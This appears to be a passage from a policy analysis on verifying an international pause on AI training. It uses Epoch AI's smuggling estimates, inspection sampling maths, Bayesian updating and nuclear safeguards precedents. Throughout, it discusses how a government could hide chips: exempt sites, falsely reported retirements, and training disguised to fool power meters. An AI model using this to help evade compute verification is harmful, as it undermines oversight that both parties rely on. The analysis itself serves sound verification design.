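The amount of plutonium unaccounted for is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken any, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, leaves with the waste and decays, and every measurement is slightly wrong. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai was about 206 kilograms of plutonium short, roughly 3% of what the plant should have separated since 1977. After checking again, officials reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Much of the rest had probably gone into waste, decayed, or never existed because calculations had overestimated the plutonium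 in the used fuel. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any of it.

A small percentage error can still be a lot of plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when accounting for material at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

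Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them individually and they don't evaporate or stick to pipes. Most errors would come from paperwork, such as a server that two companies both report or a resale that nobody records. But chip records have had far less scrutiny than plutonium records, and an error of 5% is not too pessimistic an assumption for a country that has only just started counting.

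### How much does a 5% error matter?

With a standard error of 100,000, the 95% interval for the number of missing chips is

100,000 ± 1.96 × 100,000, or about −96,000 to 296,000

The interval for the number of missing chips runs from minus 96,000 to nearly 300,000. A negative number would mean that inspectors had found more chips than the records implied, so there must be a mistake in the records. Since the interval includes zero, the whole shortfall could be a mistake too. But the true number could also be at the top of the interval, which is three times the estimate.

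An honest country with records this poor would show a shortfall of 100,000 chips or more about one time in six. If 30 honest countries of this size joined the pause, a verifier that treated every shortfall that large as cheating would wrongly accuse about five of them. The verifier could also miss real cheating, because a country that had hidden 100,000 chips would show no shortfall about one time in six.

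More accurate records narrow the interval. The table assumes that the estimated shortfall stays at 100,000.

| Standard error of the expected stock | In chips | 95% interval for missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | −96,000 to 296,000 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 22,000 to 178,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 61,000 to 139,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 96,000 to 104,000 |

At 2%, the verifier can be fairly confident that something is missing, though not that anyone has cheated. It still couldn't distinguish a much smaller number of missing chips from error. To notice a missing cluster of 1,000 chips, it would need a standard error of about 500 chips, or 0.025% of the stock, and national records are unlikely to be that accurate.

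The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. Falsified records would all be wrong in the same direction, which the interval does not account for.

### Which records would narrow the interval?

Better records of new production would barely reduce the invented country's total error at first. If factory inspectors cut the production error from 15,000 chips to zero, the total error would fall by only about 1%, because nearly all the error comes from the opening stock. That stock built up over years of production and trade, so the most valuable production records are those from before the pause. If chipmakers opened their past sales records and this cut the opening error from 95,000 to 20,000, the total error would fall to about 38,000, and the interval would run from about 25,000 to 175,000.

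New records become more important each year as new chips replace old ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes what the AI Futures Project's Plan A would require. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would all register with the government and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell. Each requirement would supply a number for the balance. The blog compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which also track a product from the factory to the pharmacy. The comparison fairly answers critics who call chip registration Orwellian, but a government in a pause would also have to convince a rival government that its chip records are true, which medicine controls don't require.

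Retirements need particular care because a country could report hidden chips as broken, and both would be missing from the data centre. If the invented country reported that 8% of its 2,000,000 chips had failed in a year and the true rate was 5%, 60,000 working chips would be missing from the count. The MIRI team knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last, so an inspector could not easily tell which rate was right. A verifier could avoid the problem by accepting a retirement only after an inspector had seen the dead chip and watched it being destroyed.

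Nuclear accountants normally begin each period with the quantity they physically counted at the end of the last one. A chip verifier could do the same and start its second year with the 1,900,000 chips it had located. The errors would shrink, but the original 100,000 missing chips would drop out of the calculation, and the country could then show a perfect balance every year. The verifier would have to keep a separate record of the old shortfall until somebody explained it.

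The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991. A material balance that began that year could not have shown whether the country's first declaration was complete. So inspectors went back through the enrichment plant's operating records and eventually found that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

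### Epoch AI's study of chips smuggled to China

Smuggling provides the best real data on chips missing from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

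The study starts with 12 cases from indictments and newspaper investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. Many of the allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

The larger case concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that they sent servers worth $2.5 billion, containing roughly 80,000 Nvidia chips, to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment gives a figure of only $510 million for servers sent to China, although it also says that most of the servers ordered ended up there.

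The other is a chip balance for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. As with a country's balance, the difference does not show where the chips went, so the model allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having reached China.

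C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only roughly 430 H100s at the 2025 price.

Because much smuggling never comes to light, Epoch AI used the cases as a starting point for an estimate. It made the estimate in two ways, both using simulations that repeatedly drew random values for each unknown.

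The first follows chips out of lawful supply chains. In simplified form, it is

smuggled chips ≈ reported chips × share of the reports that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The middle assumptions are that 80% of the reporting is accurate and 25% of smuggling comes to light. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, the midpoints of the study's ranges. The 282,000 then falls to about 190,000, and

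190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is detected. In the simplified calculation, a 10% detection rate gives 1.5 million and an 80% rate gives 190,000. Epoch AI chose its middle value partly from detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That seems right, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, and the study gives the upper end of its detection range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

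The second method is based on sales by dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Journalists had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and multiplies these by annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It allows for higher sales between April and July 2025, when the US government had also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

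Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the first. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's supply.

The combined interval looks a little too narrow. Its lower end is higher than that of either estimate because of the averaging. This narrowing would be reasonable if the two methods had unrelated errors, but both depend heavily on what journalists found, and some of the same chips appear in both. A cautious verifier might prefer the full range of the two methods, 180,000 to 2.3 million.

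### How the estimates have changed

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, thought in late 2023 that chip smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. It later estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, then projected that estimate into 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

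| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The older figure is now mostly outdated because it doesn't include the 2025 shipments. The three estimates agree reasonably well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of dealers.

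The estimates from Epoch AI and Zakaria differ partly because they assume a different mix of smuggled chips. For 2025, Epoch AI counts about 30% more physical chips than Zakaria but estimates over 50% more computing power, because it assumes that a larger share were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A verifier would need to know how many chips are missing and which model each one is.

### Smuggled chips and hidden chips

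The smugglers hid these chips from the United States, and the Chinese government may know where many of them are, so 660,000 is not a forecast of how many chips China would hide in a pause. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, officials from the United States, Europe and Asia said that China's intelligence service had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, including by smuggling. China has rejected related spying allegations as fabricated.

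If China joined a pause and declared every smuggled chip, inspectors would find more chips there than lawful trade records implied, so China's balance would be negative. Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres, might show a shortfall even though its government had hidden nothing. The two errors would cancel out in a worldwide count, which is a good reason to keep one. If China declared only the chips in the lawful records, its balance would not show the smuggled chips as missing.

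The total for China is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting lawful imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Zakaria would be shocked if this estimate were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. A national balance would have to exclude the chips used remotely, because otherwise both China and the country that hosts them would count them.

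A colleague, Nick Corvino, independently reached the same 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 installed H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. He considers shares from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The agreement between the two articles is encouraging but could easily be luck, as Corvino admits.

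*How to Catch a GPU* starts with the 4.5 million chips worldwide that Epoch AI could not trace to a specific company. About 1.1 million of these belong to owners in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace most of them, leaving about a million, which it uses as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. I would not rely on that limit, since a known owner can also lose or hide chips. For example, Megaspeed is named on its import records, but 50,000 of its chips are still unexplained.

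### Two forecasts for a pause

One member of the MIRI team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape verification under the team's draft agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. The guess allows for chips hidden before the agreement and for gaming chips modified and pooled, although pooling would be fairly easy to detect. The team expects verification to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones, and the hidden stock to shrink as chips break.

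The AI Futures Project gives larger numbers. Its scenario *AI 2040* presents a 2029 deal between the United States and China as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement estimates how much computing power China could divert if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan's policies well. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with an 80% probability that the amount is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, as quoted in a reader's comment on the follow-up post *Plan A*.

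Much of the difference between the two forecasts comes from their dates. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, that total was about 22 million. In the scenario, the total is about 200 million by the start of 2029.

| World stock | 0.1% of it | 1.4% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 22,000 | 308,000 |
| 200 million (start of 2029, in the scenario) | 200,000 | 2,800,000 |

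When applied to the 2025 stock, the AI Futures range falls within the MIRI range. So if the MIRI guess refers to a pause that starts soon, the two groups roughly agree on the share of chips that could disappear. The growth of the stock is a bigger problem for a verifier. In 2029, the same percentage would be about nine times as many chips, so the verifier would need more accurate records just to keep the number of missing chips constant.

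The forecasts also measure different things. The MIRI guess is for chips that verifiers fail to find, apparently worldwide. The AI Futures estimate covers only chips that China could acquire without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", though American officials might still be suspicious. According to a reply in the same discussion, the 1.5 million figure does not account for inspectors finding the chips later. The scenario itself describes a secret Chinese project that uses only about 500,000 chips. Beijing would also want an estimate for the United States, which neither forecast provides.

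Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is a useful check on both. At the median, smugglers had already moved 3% of the world's AI computing power into China, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures range. The comparison is inexact because the smugglers had more than a year, faced weaker enforcement than Plan A would impose, and left plenty of evidence. But it makes 1.4% look optimistic as an upper limit for a government with smuggled chips to draw on and several years to prepare. The AI Futures team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

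A few hundred thousand hidden H100-equivalents seems a sensible number to plan for if a pause begins in the next year or so. This is near the top of the MIRI range. A verifier that planned for only 10,000 would be assuming that nearly everything went well.

### Why exempt chips need their own line

All these estimates concern chips that nobody can find. The invented country's 200,000 exempt chips count as located, so they would not appear in a summary that gave only the number of missing chips. The verifier should report the exempt chips separately.

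| Line | H100-equivalents | How the verifier gets the number | Does it know what the chips compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located and monitored | 1,700,000 | Inspectors count them | Yes, within limits |
| Located but exempt | 200,000 | The government reports them, or inspectors count them at the gate | No |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 (−96,000 to 296,000) | It subtracts the located chips from the expected stock | No, and some may not exist |

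If inspectors found all 100,000 missing chips and began to monitor them, the count would be complete and coverage would rise from 85% to 90%. Better records could not raise it further, because the other 10% would still be exempt from inspection.

Missing chips and unobserved exempt chips total 300,000, or between 200,000 and 496,000 once the error is included. The range stops at 200,000 because the number of missing chips can't be less than zero. The total is useful for estimating a worst case, but the separate figures are better for deciding what to do next. More accurate records could reduce the number of missing chips, while only a change in the exemption or some form of managed access could reduce the number of unobserved exempt chips.

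The lines also affect each other. If inspectors cannot count exempt chips at the gate, they have to subtract whatever number the government reports. If the government reports 200,000 but only 150,000 are at the exempt sites, the true shortfall is 150,000 chips, but the verifier will calculate 100,000.

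## What does finding nothing prove?

The verifier in the invented country will look for the missing chips, and most of its visits will find nothing. The more likely those visits were to uncover any violation, the more reassuring that result is. Inspectors reported no violation in Iraq during the 1980s, although Iraq had a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA now says in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that absolute assurance is not possible and it seeks "credible assurances" instead.

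A verifier can roughly estimate that credibility in numbers. The examples below use illustrative inputs chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured these inputs for a real AI agreement.

### Checking 200 racks out of 1,000

Suppose a declared data centre has 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold its chips, and 10 of them are doing forbidden work. Inspectors choose 200 racks at random. The chance that they pass over the first violating rack is 800 in 1,000. If they do, the chance that they also pass over the next one is 799 in 999, and so on for all ten:

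800/1,000 × 799/999 × … × 791/991 ≈ 0.11

The inspectors therefore have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. The formula for sampling logged work, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, gives 87%, because it applies when the same rack can be picked twice. The difference is negligible when inspectors sample a tiny part of the whole, but here they sample a fifth of the racks.

The same sample is much less likely to find a single rack. How much this matters depends on what the racks could do. The table assumes that each rack holds 32 H100s and uses the lower speed assumptions.

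| Violating racks | Chance that inspectors find at least one | Time the racks need to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 67% | 6 months |
| 10 | 89% | 3 months |
| 20 | 99% | 6 weeks |

Fortunately, random inspection is weakest against the violations that would take longest. Inspectors who find nothing can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14 of the 1,000 racks violate the rules, but they cannot conclude that every rack complies.

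IAEA inspectors plan their samples in a similar way. They start from the amount of nuclear material that would matter, work out the fewest items a state could take it from, and choose a sample large enough to give the detection probability they need. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the method's weak assumption that every item in a group contains the same amount.

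Racks also vary widely in computing power. One with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s, so two could do the work of the ten older racks. If inspectors still chose 200 racks at random, their chance of finding at least one of the two would be only 36%. They could raise it by sorting the racks by computing power and checking a larger share of the powerful ones.

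As with sampled logs, the calculation requires a complete list and a test that recognises forbidden work, so it provides no evidence about racks in an exempt hall.

### Three methods with the same blind spot

Inspectors have no list of undeclared sites from which to draw a sample, so they have to combine several imperfect ways of searching. Suppose that satellite images have a 40% chance of revealing a covert project within a year, chip records 30% and informants 30%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three fail is

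0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29

and together they find the project about 71% of the time. Independent means that the failure of one method tells the verifier nothing about whether the others will fail.

Real methods probably won't be independent. Suppose that half of all covert projects are large and half are small, and that every method misses every small one. Methods that find 40%, 30% and 30% of all projects must then find 80%, 60% and 60% of the large ones. Together they would find 97% of the large projects and none of the small ones, or 48% overall. A verifier that measured each method separately and multiplied the failure rates would still report 71%.

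A verifier who doesn't know how the methods overlap can only say that their combined chance of finding a project is between 40% and 100%. It is 40% if chip records and informants expose only projects that satellites would have found anyway, and 100% if no two methods ever find the same project.

In an AI pause, the detection methods are likely to miss the same sites, because heat, power use and cooling equipment all become less noticeable as a site shrinks. Informants are a partial exception, since a technician at a small site knows as much about it as one at a large site. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, which makes human sources less effective too. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open-source research to work best alongside inspections of suspect sites, but they expect a well-hidden site with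 tight security to be hard to detect with any of these methods. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would raise the calculated chance of detection much more than the real chance.

### Updating after an empty search

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The verifier starts with a prior, its estimate before the search. After a search that finds nothing, the revised chance that a covert project exists is

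prior × chance of missing it ÷ (prior × chance of missing it + 1 − prior)

If 200 of 1,000 countries have a covert project, the prior is 20%. A search with a 71% chance of finding a project would expose 141 of them and miss 59. It would also find nothing in the 800 countries without one. Of the 859 countries where the search finds nothing, 59 have a project, or about 7%.

Now suppose that half of the 200 projects are inside exempt sites that no method covers. The search finds 71 of the 100 projects outside those sites and none of the 100 inside. It finds nothing in 929 countries, but 129 of them have a project. The chance that a country has a project when the search finds nothing there has therefore fallen only to about 14%.

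A search that finds nothing lowers the risk by 13 percentage points if no sites are exempt, but by only six if some are. The seven-point difference measures the coverage lost to the exemption. Negotiators may find it more useful than a count of exempt chips because it shows how much the exemption affects their confidence that the other side is complying.

Most of the remaining risk is in exempt sites, which hold 100 of the 129 undiscovered projects. The chance that a country has a project in an exempt site has risen slightly, from 10% to 10.8%, because the search has eliminated some of the countries with projects elsewhere. Even a perfect search outside the exempt sites would leave the total chance of a project at 11%.

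The choice of prior makes a large difference.

| Chance of a covert project before the search | After finding nothing, if no sites are exempt | After finding nothing, if half of projects would be in exempt sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 23% | 39% |

Two governments could therefore accept the same inspection report and still disagree about whether to stay in the agreement. A rival that initially put the chance of secret activity at 50% would still put it at 39% after the report, which would not reassure its generals. The verifier could avoid part of this dispute by publishing the chance that its search would have found secret activity if there were any, and letting each government apply its own prior.

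The 50% share for exempt sites is also a guess, and it may be too low, because a government that wanted to cheat would know where inspectors cannot look. If 90% of covert projects would be in exempt sites, a search that found nothing would lower the risk only from 20% to 19%.

### How long would detection take?

A detection probability means little unless it covers a stated period. If the combined methods have a 71% chance of finding a project in a year, and the chance is spread evenly over the year, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 29 days, the time 1,000 H100s need to reach the MIRI draft's limit. With 10,000 H100s, the project needs only three days, and the chance of finding it in that time is 1%. So the verifier would probably learn of a determined project eventually, but well after its first forbidden run.

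Searching year after year helps detect long-running projects, provided the search can reach them. The next table continues the example with a 20% prior. It assumes that any project existed from the start and that each year's search is independent of the others.

| Years of finding nothing | Chance of a covert project, if no sites are exempt | If half of projects would be in exempt sites |
|---|---|---|
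| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 14% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 11% |

After three years, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the exemption, and more searching would not reduce that doubt. In practice, a government could also start a project in year two, so even the middle column is too optimistic.

Nuclear inspectors have had explicit time targets since 1977, when an advisory group gave the IAEA provisional numbers for the amount of material that matters, the detection time, the detection probability and the chance of a false alarm (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The standard goals are to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

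Cochran thinks these goals are too slow. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so a state whose diversion was detected after a month might already have a weapon. He adds that even detection within ten days would be too late for diplomacy, because IAEA staff would not have time to write a report and get it through the Board of Governors to the Security Council. He also says that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

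A pause has the same problem in a sharper form. Detection is timely only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs

Under the MIRI draft's five-day dispute procedure, a verifier that noticed a 10,000-chip run on the day it began could still be waiting for an answer when the run finished.

Instruments at declared sites can detect violations much faster than a search can find hidden sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could detect training hidden in what an operator had declared as inference. The method works only at sites with a meter, but over a long run it caught most of the disguised training within a day. The strongest disguise tested still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. A 29-day run on 1,000 chips would therefore take about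 56 days, which gives inspectors nearly twice as long to act.

### Estimating how many sites nobody has found

The chip balance uses records to estimate how many chips are missing. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists of sites to estimate how many sites are on neither list. The method dates from the nineteenth century, and biologists developed it for counting animals. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell give the classic example of catching some fish in a pond, tagging them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If many fish in the second batch have tags, the pond probably doesn't hold many more fish.

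Suppose that analysts find 80 sites in satellite images and 60 in utility records, and that 40 sites are on both lists. The utility records contain half of the 80 satellite sites. If those 80 are typical, the records contain half of all sites, and the total is

80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120

The two lists together name 100 different sites, so 20 remain unseen. The overlap could have been somewhat different by chance, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 105 to 134 sites in total, or 5 to 34 unseen.

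According to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, the method requires the second sample to be independent of the first and the marked individuals to be representative. Data centres would probably fail both conditions, because large ones are easier to find by any search technique. The next table shows a country with 225 sites that would produce the same lists.

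| | Large sites | Small sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| In satellite images | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| In utility records | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On both lists | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The formula still gives a total of 120, which implies 20 unseen sites, when there are 125. Analysts could correct this by applying the formula to large and small sites separately. That gives 50 large sites and 175 small ones, which is correct, but the estimate for small sites depends on only four that appear on both lists. If analysts missed one of those four matches, perhaps because the utility listed the site under another company's name, the estimate would rise from 175 to 233.

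No such repair works for sites that neither source could ever record, so the estimate leaves them out. Utility records may omit a secret military base, and a satellite image may show the base without showing that it contains AI chips. If there were 30 such sites, the lists would still have 80 and 60 entries, with 40 in common, and the formula would still give 120.

A third list would help with some errors. *Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* explains that three lists sort the population into eight groups, one for each combination of lists. Analysts can count seven groups and use those counts to estimate the eighth, which is missing from all three lists. They can also check whether some lists tend to include the same sites. But a third list drawn from, say, building permits may omit the same military base.

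### Stolen uranium and 21 seizures

Stanev and Fetter (2017), in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, applied capture-recapture and several other methods to the black market in plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They could not determine from official accounts how much was missing. The American plutonium balance alone has a gap of about 2,400 kilograms, but most or all of it is probably an accounting error. They started instead from 21 publicly reported seizures between 1992 and 2015, totaling about 20 kilograms.

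One of their methods borrowed the share that authorities seize in other black markets, which ranges from 4–19% for elephant ivory to 24–43% for cocaine. This gave an even chance that less than 65 to 95 kilograms remained at large. Another used the yearly number of seizures of any radioactive material around the Black Sea. If authorities intercept most of a steady flow, that number should hardly change from year to year, so larger swings mean they are probably catching a smaller share. After a correction for unusually large swings, this method suggested that they catch about 15%.

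To apply capture-recapture, Stanev and Fetter treated two seizures of material from the same source as a capture and a recapture, and assumed that the 21 seizures included one such match. This gave an estimate of about 105 smuggled items, with a standard deviation of about 70, which implies that authorities had seized about a fifth of them. With no match, the general formula would have given an infinite number.

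Their best estimate across the methods was about 80 kilograms. They then allowed for shipments larger than any authorities had seized, using a formula by Alan Turing and Irving Good that estimates the chance of something unseen from the number of things seen exactly once. This raised the best estimate to 180 kilograms, with a range of 90 to 250, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons.

Stanev and Fetter call their assumptions "highly questionable", with good reason. Adding one more case, a reported attempt to steal 18.5 kilograms near Chelyabinsk in 1998, would double their estimate from 80 kilograms to 160. Their methods roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they all use the same 21 seizures to convert their results to kilograms. Nobody can check the estimate against the true amount, which is unknown.

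A pause would probably leave analysts with similar data, at best a few discovered clusters and some doubtful links between them. They could use the same methods to judge whether to worry about two more clusters or two hundred, but not to claim that exactly 20 remain.

### The cost of false alarms

A verifier can raise its detection rate by treating more things as suspicious, but it will then investigate more innocent people. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could each hold 1,000 chips, and five of them contain a covert cluster. A screening method that flags 90% of the real clusters and 1% of the innocent buildings would produce four or five real alarms and about 100 false ones. Inspectors making two visits a week would need a year to check them all.

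A stricter method might flag half of the real clusters and 0.1% of the innocent buildings. Inspectors would then have only about a dozen buildings to visit, but half of the clusters would never be inspected. How strict the method should be depends on how many inspections the agreement allows, how much each one costs, and how much it strains goodwill. A country that has already admitted inspectors to 100 harmless warehouses may be reluctant to let them into another.

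At nuclear sites, the IAEA compares the reported and measured values of each item that inspectors select. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that a difference above a threshold counts as an alarm, and the IAEA then investigates the cause. Inspectors verifying a pause should also treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of guilt, particularly if the agreement lets parties use force against a suspected violator.

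Continuous monitoring creates many more chances for error. If a verifier tests 1,000 clusters every day with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it should expect one false alarm a day. The study of power meters used an anytime-valid test, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the verifier looks at the data. The verifier still has to choose that level, and with thousands of meters even a low one will produce some false alarms.

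### Where could the detection rates come from?

The detection rates used so far have been invented, and the literature has few real ones to replace them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks its 28 methods by priority, based on an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. That is a reasonable way to decide what to study first, but a verifier can't use it to work out whether interviews find 10% of forbidden projects or 60%.

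The most direct way to measure how often inspectors find violations is to plant some. Testers set up a harmless imitation of forbidden work, do not tell the inspectors where it is, and record whether and how quickly they find it. Establishing a high detection rate takes many trials. If inspectors find 18 of 20 planted violations, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that they find at least 95% of violations, inspectors would have to find 59 planted violations in a row.

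Planted tests also tend to overstate how well inspectors detect violations, because testers plant the violations they have thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two earlier studies of software that judges from a chip's activity or electric current whether the chip is training a model. In one study, the software scored 98%, but its detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise that the researchers had not used when building the software. In the other, the rate fell to between 48% and 88% against a similar disguise, although a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

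In the example of the 1,000 racks, if inspectors recognised a violating rack only 43% of the time, their chance of finding at least one of the ten would fall from 89% to about 59%. It would fall to 38% if the disguise either worked on all ten racks or failed on all ten. The rival government should therefore design some of the planted violations, since it has the strongest reason to look for weaknesses that the inspectors have missed.

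Governments could extend this to undeclared sites. Each could set up a few small clusters on its own territory, deposit their locations in a sealed record, and see whether the other side found them. The record would have to exist beforehand, or a government caught cheating could claim that its secret site was a test. But governments would learn nothing about exempt sites from the planted ones unless the host agreed to let inspectors search the exempt sites, which would then no longer be fully exempt.

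For the rest, a verifier has to rely on expert forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's estimate of how many chips China could divert. The team's *Additional research for Plan A* says that more work could significantly improve its analysis of covert projects. Such forecasts are hard to improve through experience because the forecasters may never learn the answer. To help with this, a verifier could have the same people predict the results of planted tests, which have known answers, and give more weight to those who predict them well. But someone who predicts tests on declared racks well may still be a poor judge of what a foreign army would hide.

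### How should a verifier report coverage?

Single figures for coverage are easy to misread. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures team thinks verifiers could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That figure doesn't show how uncertain the team is. The upper end of its range for how many chips China could divert is 14 times the lower end.

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) offers a better model. It tried to estimate, very roughly, the largest hidden stockpile or production programme that might escape detection. A pause verifier could state the largest cluster it might have missed. It could also report how its chance of detecting a cluster changes with the cluster's size, as *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* does for nuclear material. That study,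 by researchers at the IAEA and in the United States, estimates detection probabilities for diversions from zero to twice the amount considered significant.

The verifier should report coverage as a range, with separate figures for exempt, classified and undeclared activity. The IAEA already has separate objectives for detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared activity anywhere else in the country. The table shows what a report on the invented country might contain, assuming that 100,000 of its monitored chips are in classified sites under managed access. The detection chances are illustrative.

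| Activity | H100-equivalents | Chance of detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP within 30 days | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly monitored | 1,600,000 | 85–98% | Better instruments and more samples |
| Classified, under managed access | 100,000 | 40–80% | Recording devices that both sides trust |
| Exempt from inspection | 200,000 | Close to zero | A narrower exemption |
| Undeclared | 0 to 296,000 | 5–20% for a cluster of 1,000 chips | Better chip records and more informants |

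A site that is both classified and exempt belongs on the exempt line, since inspectors cannot see inside it, and the verifier should count it only once.

The country's overall coverage is therefore also a range. If no chips are missing and managed access works, the verifier can observe 1,700,000 of 1,900,000 chips, or 89%. If 296,000 are missing and managed access would not reveal a violation, the verifier can observe 1,600,000 of 2,196,000, or 73%. The earlier figure of 85% is within this range, but it does not show how uncertain the coverage is.

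The figures in a table like this are worth calculating even if governments object that they would show a violator where to hide prohibited work. A government planning a violation will already know which of its own sites the inspectors cannot enter. To address the concern, the parties could reasonably keep the detailed figures among themselves and publish broader ranges.

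## How far could unobserved work get?

A government can learn from a coverage report how many chips nobody observes, but it also needs to know what someone could build with them. That depends on how many chips a covert project has, how long it runs, who works on it, which algorithms they know, and whether they start from a copy of an existing model. Two projects could leave the same gap in coverage and pose very different risks, as in this invented example.

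| | Less dangerous project | More dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000, scattered over hundreds of small sites | 100,000, in a few sites with fast links |
| Time | One year before inspectors find it | Ten years |
| Algorithms | Those that were public when the pause began | New ones, copied from lawful research since then |
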